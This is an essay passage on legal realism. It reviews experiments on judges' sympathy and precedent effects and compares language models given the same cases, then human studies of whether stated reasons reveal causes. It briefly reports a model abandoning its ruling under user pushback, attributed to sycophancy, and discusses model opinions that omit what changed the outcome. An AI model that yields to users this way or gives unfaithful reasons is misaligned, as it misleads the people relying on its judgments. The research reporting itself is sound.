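Wistrich and colleagues found a larger gap when they gave 138 judges in New York and Canada a case about medical marijuana. The law protected a patient without a registration card if a physician "has stated" under oath that marijuana was likely to help. The defendant had obtained his physician's statement only after his arrest. In one version he was an unemployed nineteen-year-old on probation for beating his ex-girlfriend, and 54% of judges dismissed the charge. In the other he was a fifty-five-year-old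 accountant dying of bone cancer, and 84% dismissed it.

Wistrich and colleagues attribute the gap to feelings, since whether a statement made after the arrest satisfies the law shouldn't depend on who the defendant is. But the law covered "serious or debilitating" conditions, and the young man's physician had said that his mild seizures were not debilitating. Some judges may have ruled against him on that legal ground. The visa case is cleaner evidence, though its gap is about half as large.

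Sympathy seemed to matter less when judges had other people in mind. In another of these experiments, 231 Minnesota judges had to decide whether a city could strip-search everyone who entered its jail. When the plaintiff sued alone, 84% ruled for a student arrested at a protest and 50% for an armed robber. When the plaintiff sued on behalf of everyone the city had searched, the figures were 65% and 51%, though the change in the gap was only marginally significant. An earlier version of the problem, with Ohio appellate judges, produced no sympathy effect. In that version, 63% ruled against the city when the plaintiff was a robber and 48% when she was a Catholic nun, a difference that could easily be chance.

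In the marijuana case, Wistrich and colleagues did not ask the judges for reasons, but they presume that the judges could have given plausible ones. A judge who dismissed the charge could say that the text sets no deadline for the physician's statement, and a judge who refused could say that late statements invite abuse. This presumption is probably right, but it is untested, and having to write reasons might have changed some of the rulings. Liu (2018) tested that possibility separately in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*

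### Two generals

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, asked judges to give reasons for their decisions. The participants were US federal judges at a seminar at Harvard. They had fifty minutes with the file of an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal, which they read on an iPad. The file held briefs from both sides, a statement of agreed facts, the trial court's judgment, the tribunal's statute and one precedent. Like many real files, it was far too long to read in full.

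The most senior officer in the army of a state next to Bosnia appealed his conviction for aiding and abetting the crimes of an armed group in Bosnia. He had sent the group ammunition, fuel and officers, knowing it was shelling and massacring civilians, and the trial court had sentenced him to 27 years. The appeal depended on one legal question, whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes. If it does, he had to be acquitted, because he had supported the group's war effort as a whole. If it is enough that he knew of the crimes and that his help contributed substantially to them, the conviction stood.

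For half of the judges, the defendant was General Vuković, a Serb who had become chairman of the United Serbia Party after retiring from the army. At his trial he said his only regret about the war was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. For the other half, the defendant was General Horvat, a Croat who had expressed deep regret for the bloodshed and joined a reconciliation commission. A judge might properly consider remorse when choosing a sentence, but it is irrelevant to what aiding and abetting means.

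Spamann and Klöhn also varied the precedent. In one version, the tribunal's appeals chamber had recently said in *Vasiljević* that aiding and abetting requires specific direction. In the other, it had said in *Šainović* that specific direction is not required. Neither precedent was binding. The facts of both cases differed from those of the case being judged, and a court may treat dictum, a remark that an earlier court didn't need for its decision, as advice only.

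The study's *Online Appendix* lists every judge's decision. These are the numbers who affirmed the conviction:

| Defendant | Precedent for him (*Vasiljević*) | Precedent against him (*Šainović*) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Vuković | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Both | 9 of 14 (64%) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |

The choice of general made a difference of 45 percentage points, while the choice of precedent made almost none, and that small difference was in the opposite direction to the one the precedent supported. Law professors surveyed by Spamann and Klöhn had expected the precedent to matter more.

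(The table has 32 judges, while later papers count 31. They presumably leave out a judge who wrote only that there wasn't enough time to form a judgment.)

Thirty-two judges is a small sample. The true effect of the general could plausibly be as low as 16 points, about the same as in the visa case. The margin of error for the precedent is around 34 points, so precedent could have mattered substantially without the study detecting it. Three judges seem to have entered the wrong vote, since they voted to reverse and then argued for affirming. Counting them as affirming leaves a gap of 40 points. In the version with *Šainović*, the prosecution's brief mistakenly said once that the precedent "required" specific direction, though the judges' written reasons suggest that nobody was misled.

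It's also unclear that the judges were responding to sympathy. The two versions of the case differed in both the general's nationality and the city under siege, which was Sarajevo for Vuković and Mostar for Horvat. About four in five of the American judges recognized names and places in the file. Some may have remembered news reports about Sarajevo and thought the Serbian general's help did more harm. Legally, that was as irrelevant as disliking him, so the finding that something irrelevant influenced the judges stands, but sympathy is only the most likely explanation.

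*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn 2024) compared the judges with 91 students at elite American law schools and found the opposite pattern. The students' decisions were strongly associated with precedent but not with the choice of general. This result is hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Kahan and colleagues that legal experience protects legal judgment. One possible but untested explanation is that students have recently learned to look for the controlling authority, while judges have learned how often they can get around it.

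### What the judges wrote about the generals

None of the judges wrote that Vuković was hateful or that Horvat deserved some credit for his remorse. Only one judge mentioned remorse, and only in passing. That judge affirmed Horvat's conviction and said that Horvat had failed to discipline his officers at the time, "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over". Twenty judges discussed the precedent. Others wrote about the statute's wording, what the general knew, or the danger of making every arms supplier a criminal.

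The judges treated the two precedents differently when the defendant was Vuković. Six discussed *Vasiljević*, which favored him, and five of the six declined to follow it, mostly on the ground that its language was dictum or out of context. Five judges discussed *Šainović*, which went against him, and all five followed it. One conceded that the passage in *Šainović* was also dictum and proposed making it law.

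That looks like the practice Llewellyn described, in which a court reads an unwelcome precedent narrowly and a welcome one broadly. But a judge with no feelings about Vuković might have done the same, because *Šainović* discusses specific direction for more than twenty pages and *Vasiljević* mentions it only in a short definition. A fairer comparison is between judges who had the same precedent but different generals. Of the six Horvat judges who discussed *Šainović*, three did not follow it, while all the Vuković judges who discussed it followed it. These numbers are tiny, but they fit what a realist would predict.

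Two of Horvat's judges accepted that the law doesn't require specific direction, which should have ended the appeal, but they reversed anyway because they thought his help had not contributed enough to the crimes. Horvat's lawyers had not argued this. Their brief said that the appeal concerned a single point of law, and nobody disputed that his help had been substantial. No judge reversed on this ground in Vuković's case.

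A reader who had only one of these opinions could seldom tell whether the general's character had influenced it. The influence shows up only when someone counts the outcomes across all the decisions. Two of Horvat's judges and one of Vuković's, for example, dismissed the language in *Vasiljević* as dictum, in much the same words.

In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) studied this step directly through experiments with sitting Chinese judges. They start from the observation that judges rarely reveal their real reasoning when something they know they should ignore has influenced them. The experiments first confirmed that factors outside the law can affect decisions, then showed that judges may use a range of legal techniques to rationalize the biased result. Blocking one technique, for instance by making a precedent clearer, may therefore only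 lead a judge to use another, as Horvat's two judges went from the law of specific direction to the size of his contribution.

### The same appeal in seven countries

*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) reports the results of giving the war crimes appeal to judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany and India as well. With the Americans, 299 judges took part. The appeal was based on the real prosecution of the Yugoslav general Momčilo Perišić, whose conviction the tribunal had overturned because his help was not specifically directed at the crimes. Outside the United States, the researchers added a third precedent, which they made as strong as they could. They changed the names in the Perišić decision and gave it to some of the judges, who therefore had a precedent that acquitted a man on exactly the same facts.

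*Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, a working paper by Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), reports the detailed results. Of the judges, 81% affirmed the conviction. The affirmance rate was only six percentage points lower with the disguised *Perišić* decision than with *Šainović*, and the choice of general made a difference of nine points. Either difference could be due to chance. A third manipulation had a clearer effect. Before the judges set a prison term, the instructions gave an example of 10, 25 or 40 years, and judges who saw a higher number tended to impose a longer sentence.

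The American gap of 45 points was therefore almost certainly a high estimate. The nine-point figure includes the 29 Americans who remained after exclusions, so the gap in the other six countries together must have been smaller still. One reason for the small gap may be that most judges everywhere thought the general was guilty, probably because the crimes were so grave. Such broad agreement can hide an effect, as it may have done in the case of the police officer's leak.

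The finding about precedent is less damning than it first appears. The judges were sitting as the tribunal's appeals chamber, so the precedent was that court's own earlier ruling, not a higher court's. The estimate is also imprecise. Spamann and colleagues say that any effect of precedent can't be much larger than that of the irrelevant facts, but their interval for the strongest precedent allows a drop from, for example, 85% affirming to 59%. They also point out that all American courts, including those that had previously decided the other way, have followed the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage. Judges follow a precedent when it plainly covers the case and a higher court will reverse them if they don't. The doubt is about whether the many precedents that courts cite affect their decisions when none of them settles the question.

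Judges in the United States spent a larger share of their time on the precedent than judges in almost any other country in the study, and most discussed it in their reasons, but it had no visible effect on their decisions. Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most had said in surveys that precedent played at most a marginal role. In the experiment, however, they spent more time on earlier cases than on statutes and usually read the cases first (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann 2021). The precedent seems to have influenced their decisions significantly, though they rarely mentioned it in their reasons.

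So a factor that a judge leaves out of an opinion may be a good legal reason. The Chinese judges' opinions were incomplete because a rule limited what they could cite. Comparing their decisions with their stated reasons would show that the opinions omitted a cause, but not that the cause was improper.

### A car accident and a cap on damages

A war crimes tribunal is far from the daily work of an American judge. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) instead gave 61 federal judges a case about an ordinary car accident, again with realistic materials and fifty minutes to decide. The legal question was which state's law governed the damages. Some states answer such questions with a rule, such as the law of the place where the accident happened. Others use a standard, such as the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute, which leaves the judge more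 discretion.

The experiment varied whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, whether the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and whether the file made the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic. The court's location determined whether the judge had to apply a rule or a standard. Klerman and Spamann had registered the design in advance, so they could not pick a convenient result afterward.

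They found no sympathy effect and at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions or that rules constrained judges more than standards did. A 2021 draft had described the evidence about rules as stronger. With 61 judges spread over eight versions, the study could have missed moderate effects of any of these kinds.

Klerman and Spamann (2021) unexpectedly found that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. If those judges simply thought that an injured person should recover her losses, they were responding to the facts, as Leiter says the realists expected. An experiment that varies which party is more likable will not detect a sense of fairness that nearly all judges share. The absence of a sympathy effect therefore does not mean that the law decided these cases.

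Holste and Spamann (2023) reviewed the research in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* and called the effect of law in direct experiments "puzzlingly weak". They add that few such experiments exist, because most researchers have varied irrelevant facts and kept the law constant. This leaves both sides short of evidence. If sympathy changes 16 rulings in 100, something else accounts for the other 84, and researchers who vary only sympathy can't tell whether it was the law.

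### Parole decisions before and after meals

The study people most often cite against human judges used real cases. In 2011, Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that Israeli parole judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a food break, and that the rate jumped back up after the break. The finding became famous as proof that justice depends on what the judge had for breakfast.

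But nobody had assigned prisoners to time slots at random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last before a break. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that much of the drop could arise if judges avoid starting a long case just before they stop, since favorable rulings take longer. Hunger may have played some part, but the drop is far too large for hunger alone to be a believable explanation. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* reports that the original study has well over a thousand citations and that legal scholars typically use it to confirm the realists' basic assumption, and it objects to the study's use as an argument for AI in law. The visa case supports the same assumption much better because it has a smaller effect and used random assignment.

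### Order, cause, sincerity and quality

The experiments provide almost no evidence on whether judges decide first and find their reasons afterward. The researchers recorded which document was on each judge's screen. In every country, judges tended to read the facts and briefs before the precedent, so most knew which general's case they had before they studied the law. But the screen log doesn't show when a judge made up her mind, or whether she changed it as she read.

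The cause charge gets the most support, but in a limited form. When the law is unsettled, facts that it treats as irrelevant do change some judges' rulings, and the judges don't mention those facts. The effect ranges from undetectable in the car accident case to 45 points in the American version of the war crimes appeal, and the larger studies suggest it is nearer the low end. Wistrich and colleagues describe this as support for a "tame" realism, in which judges follow clear law and let their feelings influence them only when the law is unclear. They did not test the wilder version, in which feelings also override clear law, because none of their cases required a judge to defy a clear statute.

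However, a judge's stated reason can affect her ruling even when a hidden influence does too. Suppose one of Vuković's judges would have acquitted Horvat on the same file. Her dislike of Vuković made a difference, but perhaps so did the argument that *Vasiljević* was dictum. If the precedent had been binding, she might have felt she had to acquit him. The psychologist Ziva Kunda, whom Wistrich and colleagues quote, found that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. On that account, the ruling required both the dislike and the argument, and the opinion reported only the argument. To show that the stated reason had no effect, researchers would have to remove it and get the same ruling. The precedent experiments attempted this, but their margins of error are too wide to settle the question.

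Whether the judges were sincere is a matter of conjecture. Wistrich and colleagues doubt that the judges knew sympathy was influencing them, and think they reasoned to themselves in ordinary legal terms while it swayed their decisions. This fits what psychologists know about motivated reasoning, but nobody asked the judges afterward whether they believed their reasons, or how they thought they would have ruled with the other defendant. A judge like the one Jerome Frank described, who knowingly found the facts against a rich litigant, would have produced the same data.

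The quality charge fails for most of the opinions about the generals. The judges mainly relied on arguments that one side's lawyers had made, and the legal question was open enough that either answer was defensible. The clearest exceptions are the two judges who reversed Horvat's conviction on a point his lawyers had not raised. A prosecutor could have attacked those two opinions from the briefs alone, without knowing how the judges felt about Horvat. The judge who called *Vasiljević* dictum was right, so Vuković's lawyers could not have attacked that point in the same way.

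## Language models given the same cases as judges

Researchers can give a language model the same file hundreds of times and change one detail, a procedure judges would not tolerate. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges. The judges had responded to the defendant's character and showed no visible response to the precedent. GPT-4o's rulings, by contrast, depended heavily on which precedent was in the file, and not on whether the defendant was the hateful Vuković or the remorseful Horvat.

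### The generals and the car accident

GPT-4o ruled as law students had, following the precedent and ignoring the general. *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of its rulings. The model's training text probably included the tribunal's real decisions, but if it had relied on memory, it would have ruled the same way whichever precedent the file contained.

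Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o less formalist. They explained legal realism to it, asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it to consider sympathy. None of this worked, and when the model did acknowledge something in the general's favor, it dismissed the point as legally irrelevant.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran tested newer models on the car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 judges. The models had to decide which state's law governed the damages. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, whether the law was a firm rule or a flexible standard. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, while the judges were reportedly correct 52% of the time.

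Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an "error", a definition they took from Klerman and Spamann. They concede that a judge who departs from the obvious answer under a standard may be using discretion the standard gives her. The 52% therefore doesn't mean that judges were wrong in half of their cases. American judges also tend to have clerks to help with technical questions like this one, so a judge alone with the file for fifty minutes probably does worse than a court would.

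### Law or justice, on instruction

Both replications concerned what the law required. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) examined what models do when the law and fairness favor different outcomes. They ran six experiments with short cases, totaling about 50,000 decisions, and compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and with legal professionals, including judges.

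People balanced law and justice, but models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, in their reasoning as well as their decisions, and models told to do justice disregarded the rules. In the case of the landlord who sent his list of damage late because he was unconscious in a hospital, this pattern suggests that a model told to follow the law would make him return the whole $1,200, while one told to do justice would let him keep the cost of the floor and give little weight to the statute.

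*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary of *Judge AI* that the Claude chatbot drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, attributes GPT-4o's formalism to something "deeply embedded in its architecture". Katz and Zamir's results make that unlikely, because GPT-4o set the rules aside when they told it to. Posner and Saran's prompts presumably failed to make it less formalist because they left it in the role of an appeals judge, which it treated as excluding sympathy. If so, whoever writes the instructions chooses between law and fairness, a choice that a human judge makes case by case.

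GPT-4o seems to favor strict enforcement even when no one is playing a judge. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, an overview of Ori Katz's research, describes contract experiments in which people sometimes waived their rights or shared a loss when the other side faced real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right.

Katz and Zamir also found that asking for reasons affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models' decisions. This is some evidence that the models' written reasons did not produce their answers, though the reasons could still correctly describe what did. Adding precedents also had little effect, which is surprising because GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent in the war crimes appeal. Perhaps the short cases already contained a clear rule, so a precedent added nothing, while in the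 appeal the precedent was the best evidence of the rule.

### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all three that Katz and Zamir tested. The best test of more recent ones is in *JusticeAxis*, for which Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, law professors and practicing lawyers wrote out three judgments: the one the court gave, a "rigid" one that applies the statute to the facts regardless of the circumstances, and an "ungrounded" one that argues from the story on legal grounds that the record doesn't support. Tu and colleagues ran models on 128 of the cases and recorded which of the three each model's outcome was closest to.

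| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to rigid | Closest to ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34% | 20% | 45% |

The four commercial models at the top together missed the court's outcome 53 times, and 39 of those misses were on the rigid side. The numbers for any one model are small; GPT-5.6, for example, missed eight cases. The three models at the bottom, which anyone can download, erred mostly in the other direction, so rigidity is not a feature of language models in general.

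The top four models usually weighed the circumstances about as the courts had, but this doesn't show that they are much less formalist than GPT-4o. Criminal law tells courts to weigh circumstances when they choose a sentence, so a formalist would do that too. I also suspect that the models recognized some of the cases. GPT-5.6 matched the exact sentence 85% of the time, and although Tu and colleagues changed the names and withheld the outcomes, recordings of all the cases had been publicly released.

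These models can be formalist without reading every rule literally. In the five experiments of *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), at least some models, like people, considered a rule's purpose as well as its text when judging whether someone had broken it. Such a model might allow an ambulance into the park in Hart's example, despite the rule against vehicles.

Results on everyday legal concepts are mixed. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares 26 models with human participants on 25 questions about what is reasonable, the test the law most often uses to judge conduct. The models' answers generally tracked people's but varied less, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. They also favored the government and corporations more than people did. This preference matters for the claim that models simply follow the law, because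 a model can ignore sympathy for individuals and still favor one kind of litigant. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) are more negative about the use Judge Newsom had in mind, arguing that models' readings of legal language are unstable and poorly matched to human judgments.

### When one side has the better advocate

A judge should neither ignore argument nor always side with the cleverer lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured where models fall between these extremes. They used 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 arguments. Twenty judge set-ups, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning, then received the facts of a case and one argument for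 each side, always from different advocates.

Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so a judge that ignored the quality of argument should pick each advocate about half the time. Their score for a pair of advocates is |m₁ − m₂| / 2n, where m₁ and m₂ are the number of trials each advocate won and n is the total number of trials. The score runs from 0, when the wins are evenly split, to 0.5, when one advocate always wins. If one advocate wins 75% of the time, the score is 0.25.

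Every set-up was persuadable to some degree. Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate (GPT-5.1) met the weakest (GPT-4o), the largest commercial models ruled for the stronger one in about 66% to 79% of trials, and one DeepSeek model did so in about 90%. Legal substance accounts for part of this. In all eight match-ups, an advocate given the arguments from the real case beat an otherwise identical one that wasn't, though by small margins. Litigants pay for good lawyers because they expect them to make a difference with human judges too, but no human judges took part, so the win rates can't show whether models are easier to sway than people.

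A low persuadability score doesn't always mean that a model judges independently. The least persuadable set-up was GPT-5-nano, a small model, with its reasoning turned down. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, it changed its ruling 58% of the time, close to what coin tosses would produce. The largest commercial models changed theirs 11% to 18% of the time. Some of that may be ordinary inconsistency, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its less common answer in 8% to 11% of runs even without any arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3% to 5% of runs but changed its ruling in 16% to 18% of swaps, so the order probably did affect its rulings.

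In the test with the oddest result, Suttle and Lillis had each model decide on the facts alone, then gave it an argument for the other side only. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw the argument in a fresh prompt, it reached the opposite result in 11% to 18% of trials. When it saw its own earlier ruling first, with the same argument as the user's reply, it switched in 55% to 66%. Suttle and Lillis blame sycophancy, a habit of giving way to the user that models pick up when companies train them to be helpful. GPT-5.1, however, became less likely to switch when it saw its own ruling. Claude's decisions therefore depended on how the argument was presented, which is as irrelevant to the law as the general's remorse. An experiment that varied only the defendant would not have revealed this effect.

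### The paradox of the official story

In the April lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Eric Posner spoke of the "paradox of the official story", the gap between how courts justify their decisions in public and how judges actually make them. The judge who ruled against the landlord for sneering cited the missed deadline in her opinion. A model trained on thousands of opinions like hers will learn that landlords who miss deadlines lose, but it will learn nothing about sneering, so it will decide new cases by the deadline. The reason she gave will therefore explain the model's decisions, even though it didn't explain her own.

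This would explain why GPT-4o resembled the students, who also learn law largely by reading opinions. It also complicates the realist argument for accepting machine-written reasons. If judges decide on hidden grounds and models learn only the stated ones, the stated grounds could cause the models' decisions even though they don't cause the judges'.

But models learn more than the reasons judges state. Opinions that report the facts in detail can reveal what influenced the court. Llewellyn traced New York's harsh rulings against buyers to falling market prices, and Zambrano's programs learned individual French judges' leanings from their published rulings. A large model's training text also includes newspapers, memoirs and quite possibly Jerome Frank's writings.

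Jury simulations show that models can imitate decisions shaped by factors outside the law when the role calls for it. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors of various political outlooks in controversial American criminal cases, making 432,000 decisions in total. The simulated jurors were harsher on defendants whose backgrounds were opposite to their own and more lenient on those who shared their backgrounds. The prompts assigned the outlooks, so this is evidence of what models can imitate, not of prejudices they would bring to a case unprompted. Still, a model that had learned only that legal decisions follow from the law could hardly have produced this pattern. Katz and Zamir likewise found that models became somewhat less formalist when asked to predict what judges would decide instead of deciding themselves. The exception was GPT-4o in the war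 crimes appeal, where asking for a prediction made no difference.

If official reasons were a good guide to what courts do, models that reasoned more thoroughly should predict courts' decisions better. Raina and colleagues checked this across 60 human-scored answers about European human rights cases. They found a correlation of 0.08, indistinguishable from zero, between how comprehensive the reasoning was and whether the prediction was right. This fits Posner's paradox, but most of the predictions were right, so a correlation would have been hard to detect.

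### Two readings of a departure from the rule

Posner and Saran ask in the introduction to *Judge AI* whether following the law more accurately made GPT-4o a better or worse judge. They think the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes in legal philosophy.

On one reading, the judges made mistakes that the model avoided. A defendant's speeches after a war can't change what aiding and abetting means, and a legislature that caps damages has already decided how much an injured person may recover. On the other reading, experienced judges know when a rule produces a bad result, and a program that always applies the rule lacks that knowledge. Posner asked in his lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" According to the summary that Claude drafted, judges' departures from strict formalism are essential to judging rather than flaws in it.

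That doesn't follow, because experienced judges may be better than students overall without being better in every way they differ. For example, an experienced driver can be safer than a learner even though he has stopped checking his mirrors.

I find the wisdom reading hard to believe in the war crimes appeal, since none of the judges defended treating the two generals differently. It is more plausible in the car accident case. If judges passed over the apparent cap on damages because they thought injured people should recover their losses, they were at least following a principle they could state in public and apply to everyone. GPT-5's perfect score doesn't settle whether judges may act on that principle against a statute, because the score counts any departure as an error.

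Consistency raises a similar problem. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, and the researchers treat this as a sign of accuracy. But a program that always produced the average would score perfectly even if the average were too harsh. Katz and Zamir, who also found that models vary much less than people, think greater consistency is generally good but has drawbacks. If many courts used one model with a slight bias toward corporations, for example, that bias would affect every close case, whereas the biases of different judges partly cancel out. Posner prefers that a human flip the coin in a case that could go either way, "so we can argue about it".

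## How far stated reasons reveal what caused a decision, in people and in language models

People can argue about a close decision more usefully if the stated reasons are faithful, meaning that they name what caused it. To measure faithfulness, researchers change one factor in a case, check whether the decision changes, and then check whether the stated reasons mention that factor. People and language models both often fail this test, though people pass some versions easily. Researchers have tested people and models on such different tasks that nobody can yet say which are more faithful.

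### Measuring faithfulness

In a hypothetical example, a language model decides a close dispute over a tenant's deposit 1,000 times and awards the tenant the money in 45% of runs. Someone then adds a sentence to the file saying that she has just lost her job, which is legally irrelevant. In 1,000 new runs, the model awards her the money 60% of the time, but only 3% of the new opinions mention the job.

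The sentence about the job produced at least 150 awards. Even if all 30 opinions that mention it are among those, the other 120 leave out something that changed the outcome, so at least 80% of the affected opinions are unfaithful. The true figure is probably higher, since some of the 30 may mention the job only when reciting the facts. Nobody can tell from the text which opinions were affected. A landlord who loses can work out only that there is at least a one-in-four chance (150 in 600) that he would have won without that sentence.

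An opinion can also cite a factor that had no effect on the decision. Suppose the opinions cite the landlord's failure to itemize the damage, but the model rules for the tenant just as often when the damage is itemized. Itemization may not have mattered, but if the landlord also missed the deadline, either failing might have been enough alone. Removing only one would then change nothing, even though the model responds to both. To find out whether itemization mattered, researchers would have to remove both failings and restore them one at a time.

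### Stockings, detergent and swinging cords

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't report what influenced them. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

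In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Students who had learned the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, such cues doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

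Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When someone got stuck, Maier casually set one cord moving, and within 45 seconds the person typically thought of turning a cord into a pendulum. Fewer than a third credited the hint, even after persistent questioning. One psychology professor said the idea had come to him complete, with an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Maier showed some people a useless hint first, and all of them credited that one and denied that the real hint had helped. Hutcheson's hunches also came to him complete, so a judge who has one may be no better able to say what prompted it.

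Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause them, much as an outsider would. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having participants read a long file about a woman applying for a counseling job and rate her. The researchers varied five details in the file, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants then said how much each detail had influenced them, while other people, who never saw the file, guessed how much such details would influence them.

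For ratings of the applicant's intelligence, the participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses did just as well (0.98). For ratings of how likable, sympathetic and flexible she was, the participants' reports correlated only weakly or negatively with the true effects (−0.31, 0.14 and 0.11). Yet on all four ratings, the participants agreed closely with the outsiders. Their reports seemed to be only as accurate as the common theory about each judgment.

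This account fits judges well because the law gives them an explicit theory of what should decide a case. A judge who asks herself why she ruled against a landlord who missed a deadline will think of the deadline, because that is an accepted reason for a landlord to lose. Her explanation will be wrong if his sneer moved her instead, and she may not notice the error. A language model that has learned from published opinions how to explain rulings also draws on accepted explanations.

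The evidence has weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out themselves. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong (though their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports). A cue may have been necessary without being the main cause, so a student who credited Tide's fame could have been partly right. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that the review of earlier research was selective, and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted. The job-applicant correlations compare group averages across only five details, so they can't show how well any one participant knew her own mind.

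### Reasons for choices people did not make

The stocking study shows that position influenced shoppers as a group, but not which shoppers it influenced. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to test individual choices. An experimenter showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps immediately, and no more than 26% when the count includes swaps they later said they had suspected.

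When Johansson and colleagues swapped the photographs, participants gave reasons for choosing faces they had rejected that were as detailed, confident and emotional as their reasons for real choices. Some cited a feature that only the substituted face had, while others cited one that only the original face had, so some explanations still reflected the real choice. The experiment shows that a fluent and confident explanation can be false, but not that ordinary explanations are, because people normally aren't deceived about what they chose. Johansson and colleagues treat the idea that people usually make up their reasons as a radical reading.

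Researchers have since repeated the result in a variety of settings (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*). In the study most relevant to law, a survey of moral opinions, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012, *Lifting the Veil of Morality*) asked 160 people in a park to rate how far they agreed with twelve statements. A hidden slip of paper then reversed two of the statements, so that a person who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of email now seemed to want to permit it. When the experimenter asked people to explain their ratings, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had just said. People missed almost a third of the reversals even on statements where they had chosen the most extreme rating.

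A judge would surely notice if a clerk's draft gave the win to the side she had decided against, but she might be less likely to notice if it reached her result by an argument she had never considered. If so, her sincere endorsement of a draft is weak evidence that she decided the case for the reasons it gives.

Hall and colleagues connect their result to Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that people reason mainly to justify themselves and persuade others. This would explain why people argue well for whatever position they hold, as Hutcheson's judge does once he has a solution. Language models can also tailor arguments to an assigned position. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, found that models summarizing Swiss judgments selected facts to suit whichever legal role the prompt gave them. But under Mercier and Sperber's theory, reasons can still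 influence decisions, since someone who expects to have to persuade others has a motive to choose a position she can defend.

The survey also poses a problem for the view that gut feelings settle moral questions and arguments only come afterward. Hall and colleagues point out that a reversed opinion should have felt wrong to anyone with a strong gut feeling about the issue. They infer that argument plays a larger part in moral judgment than this view implies.

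### When people know their own reasons

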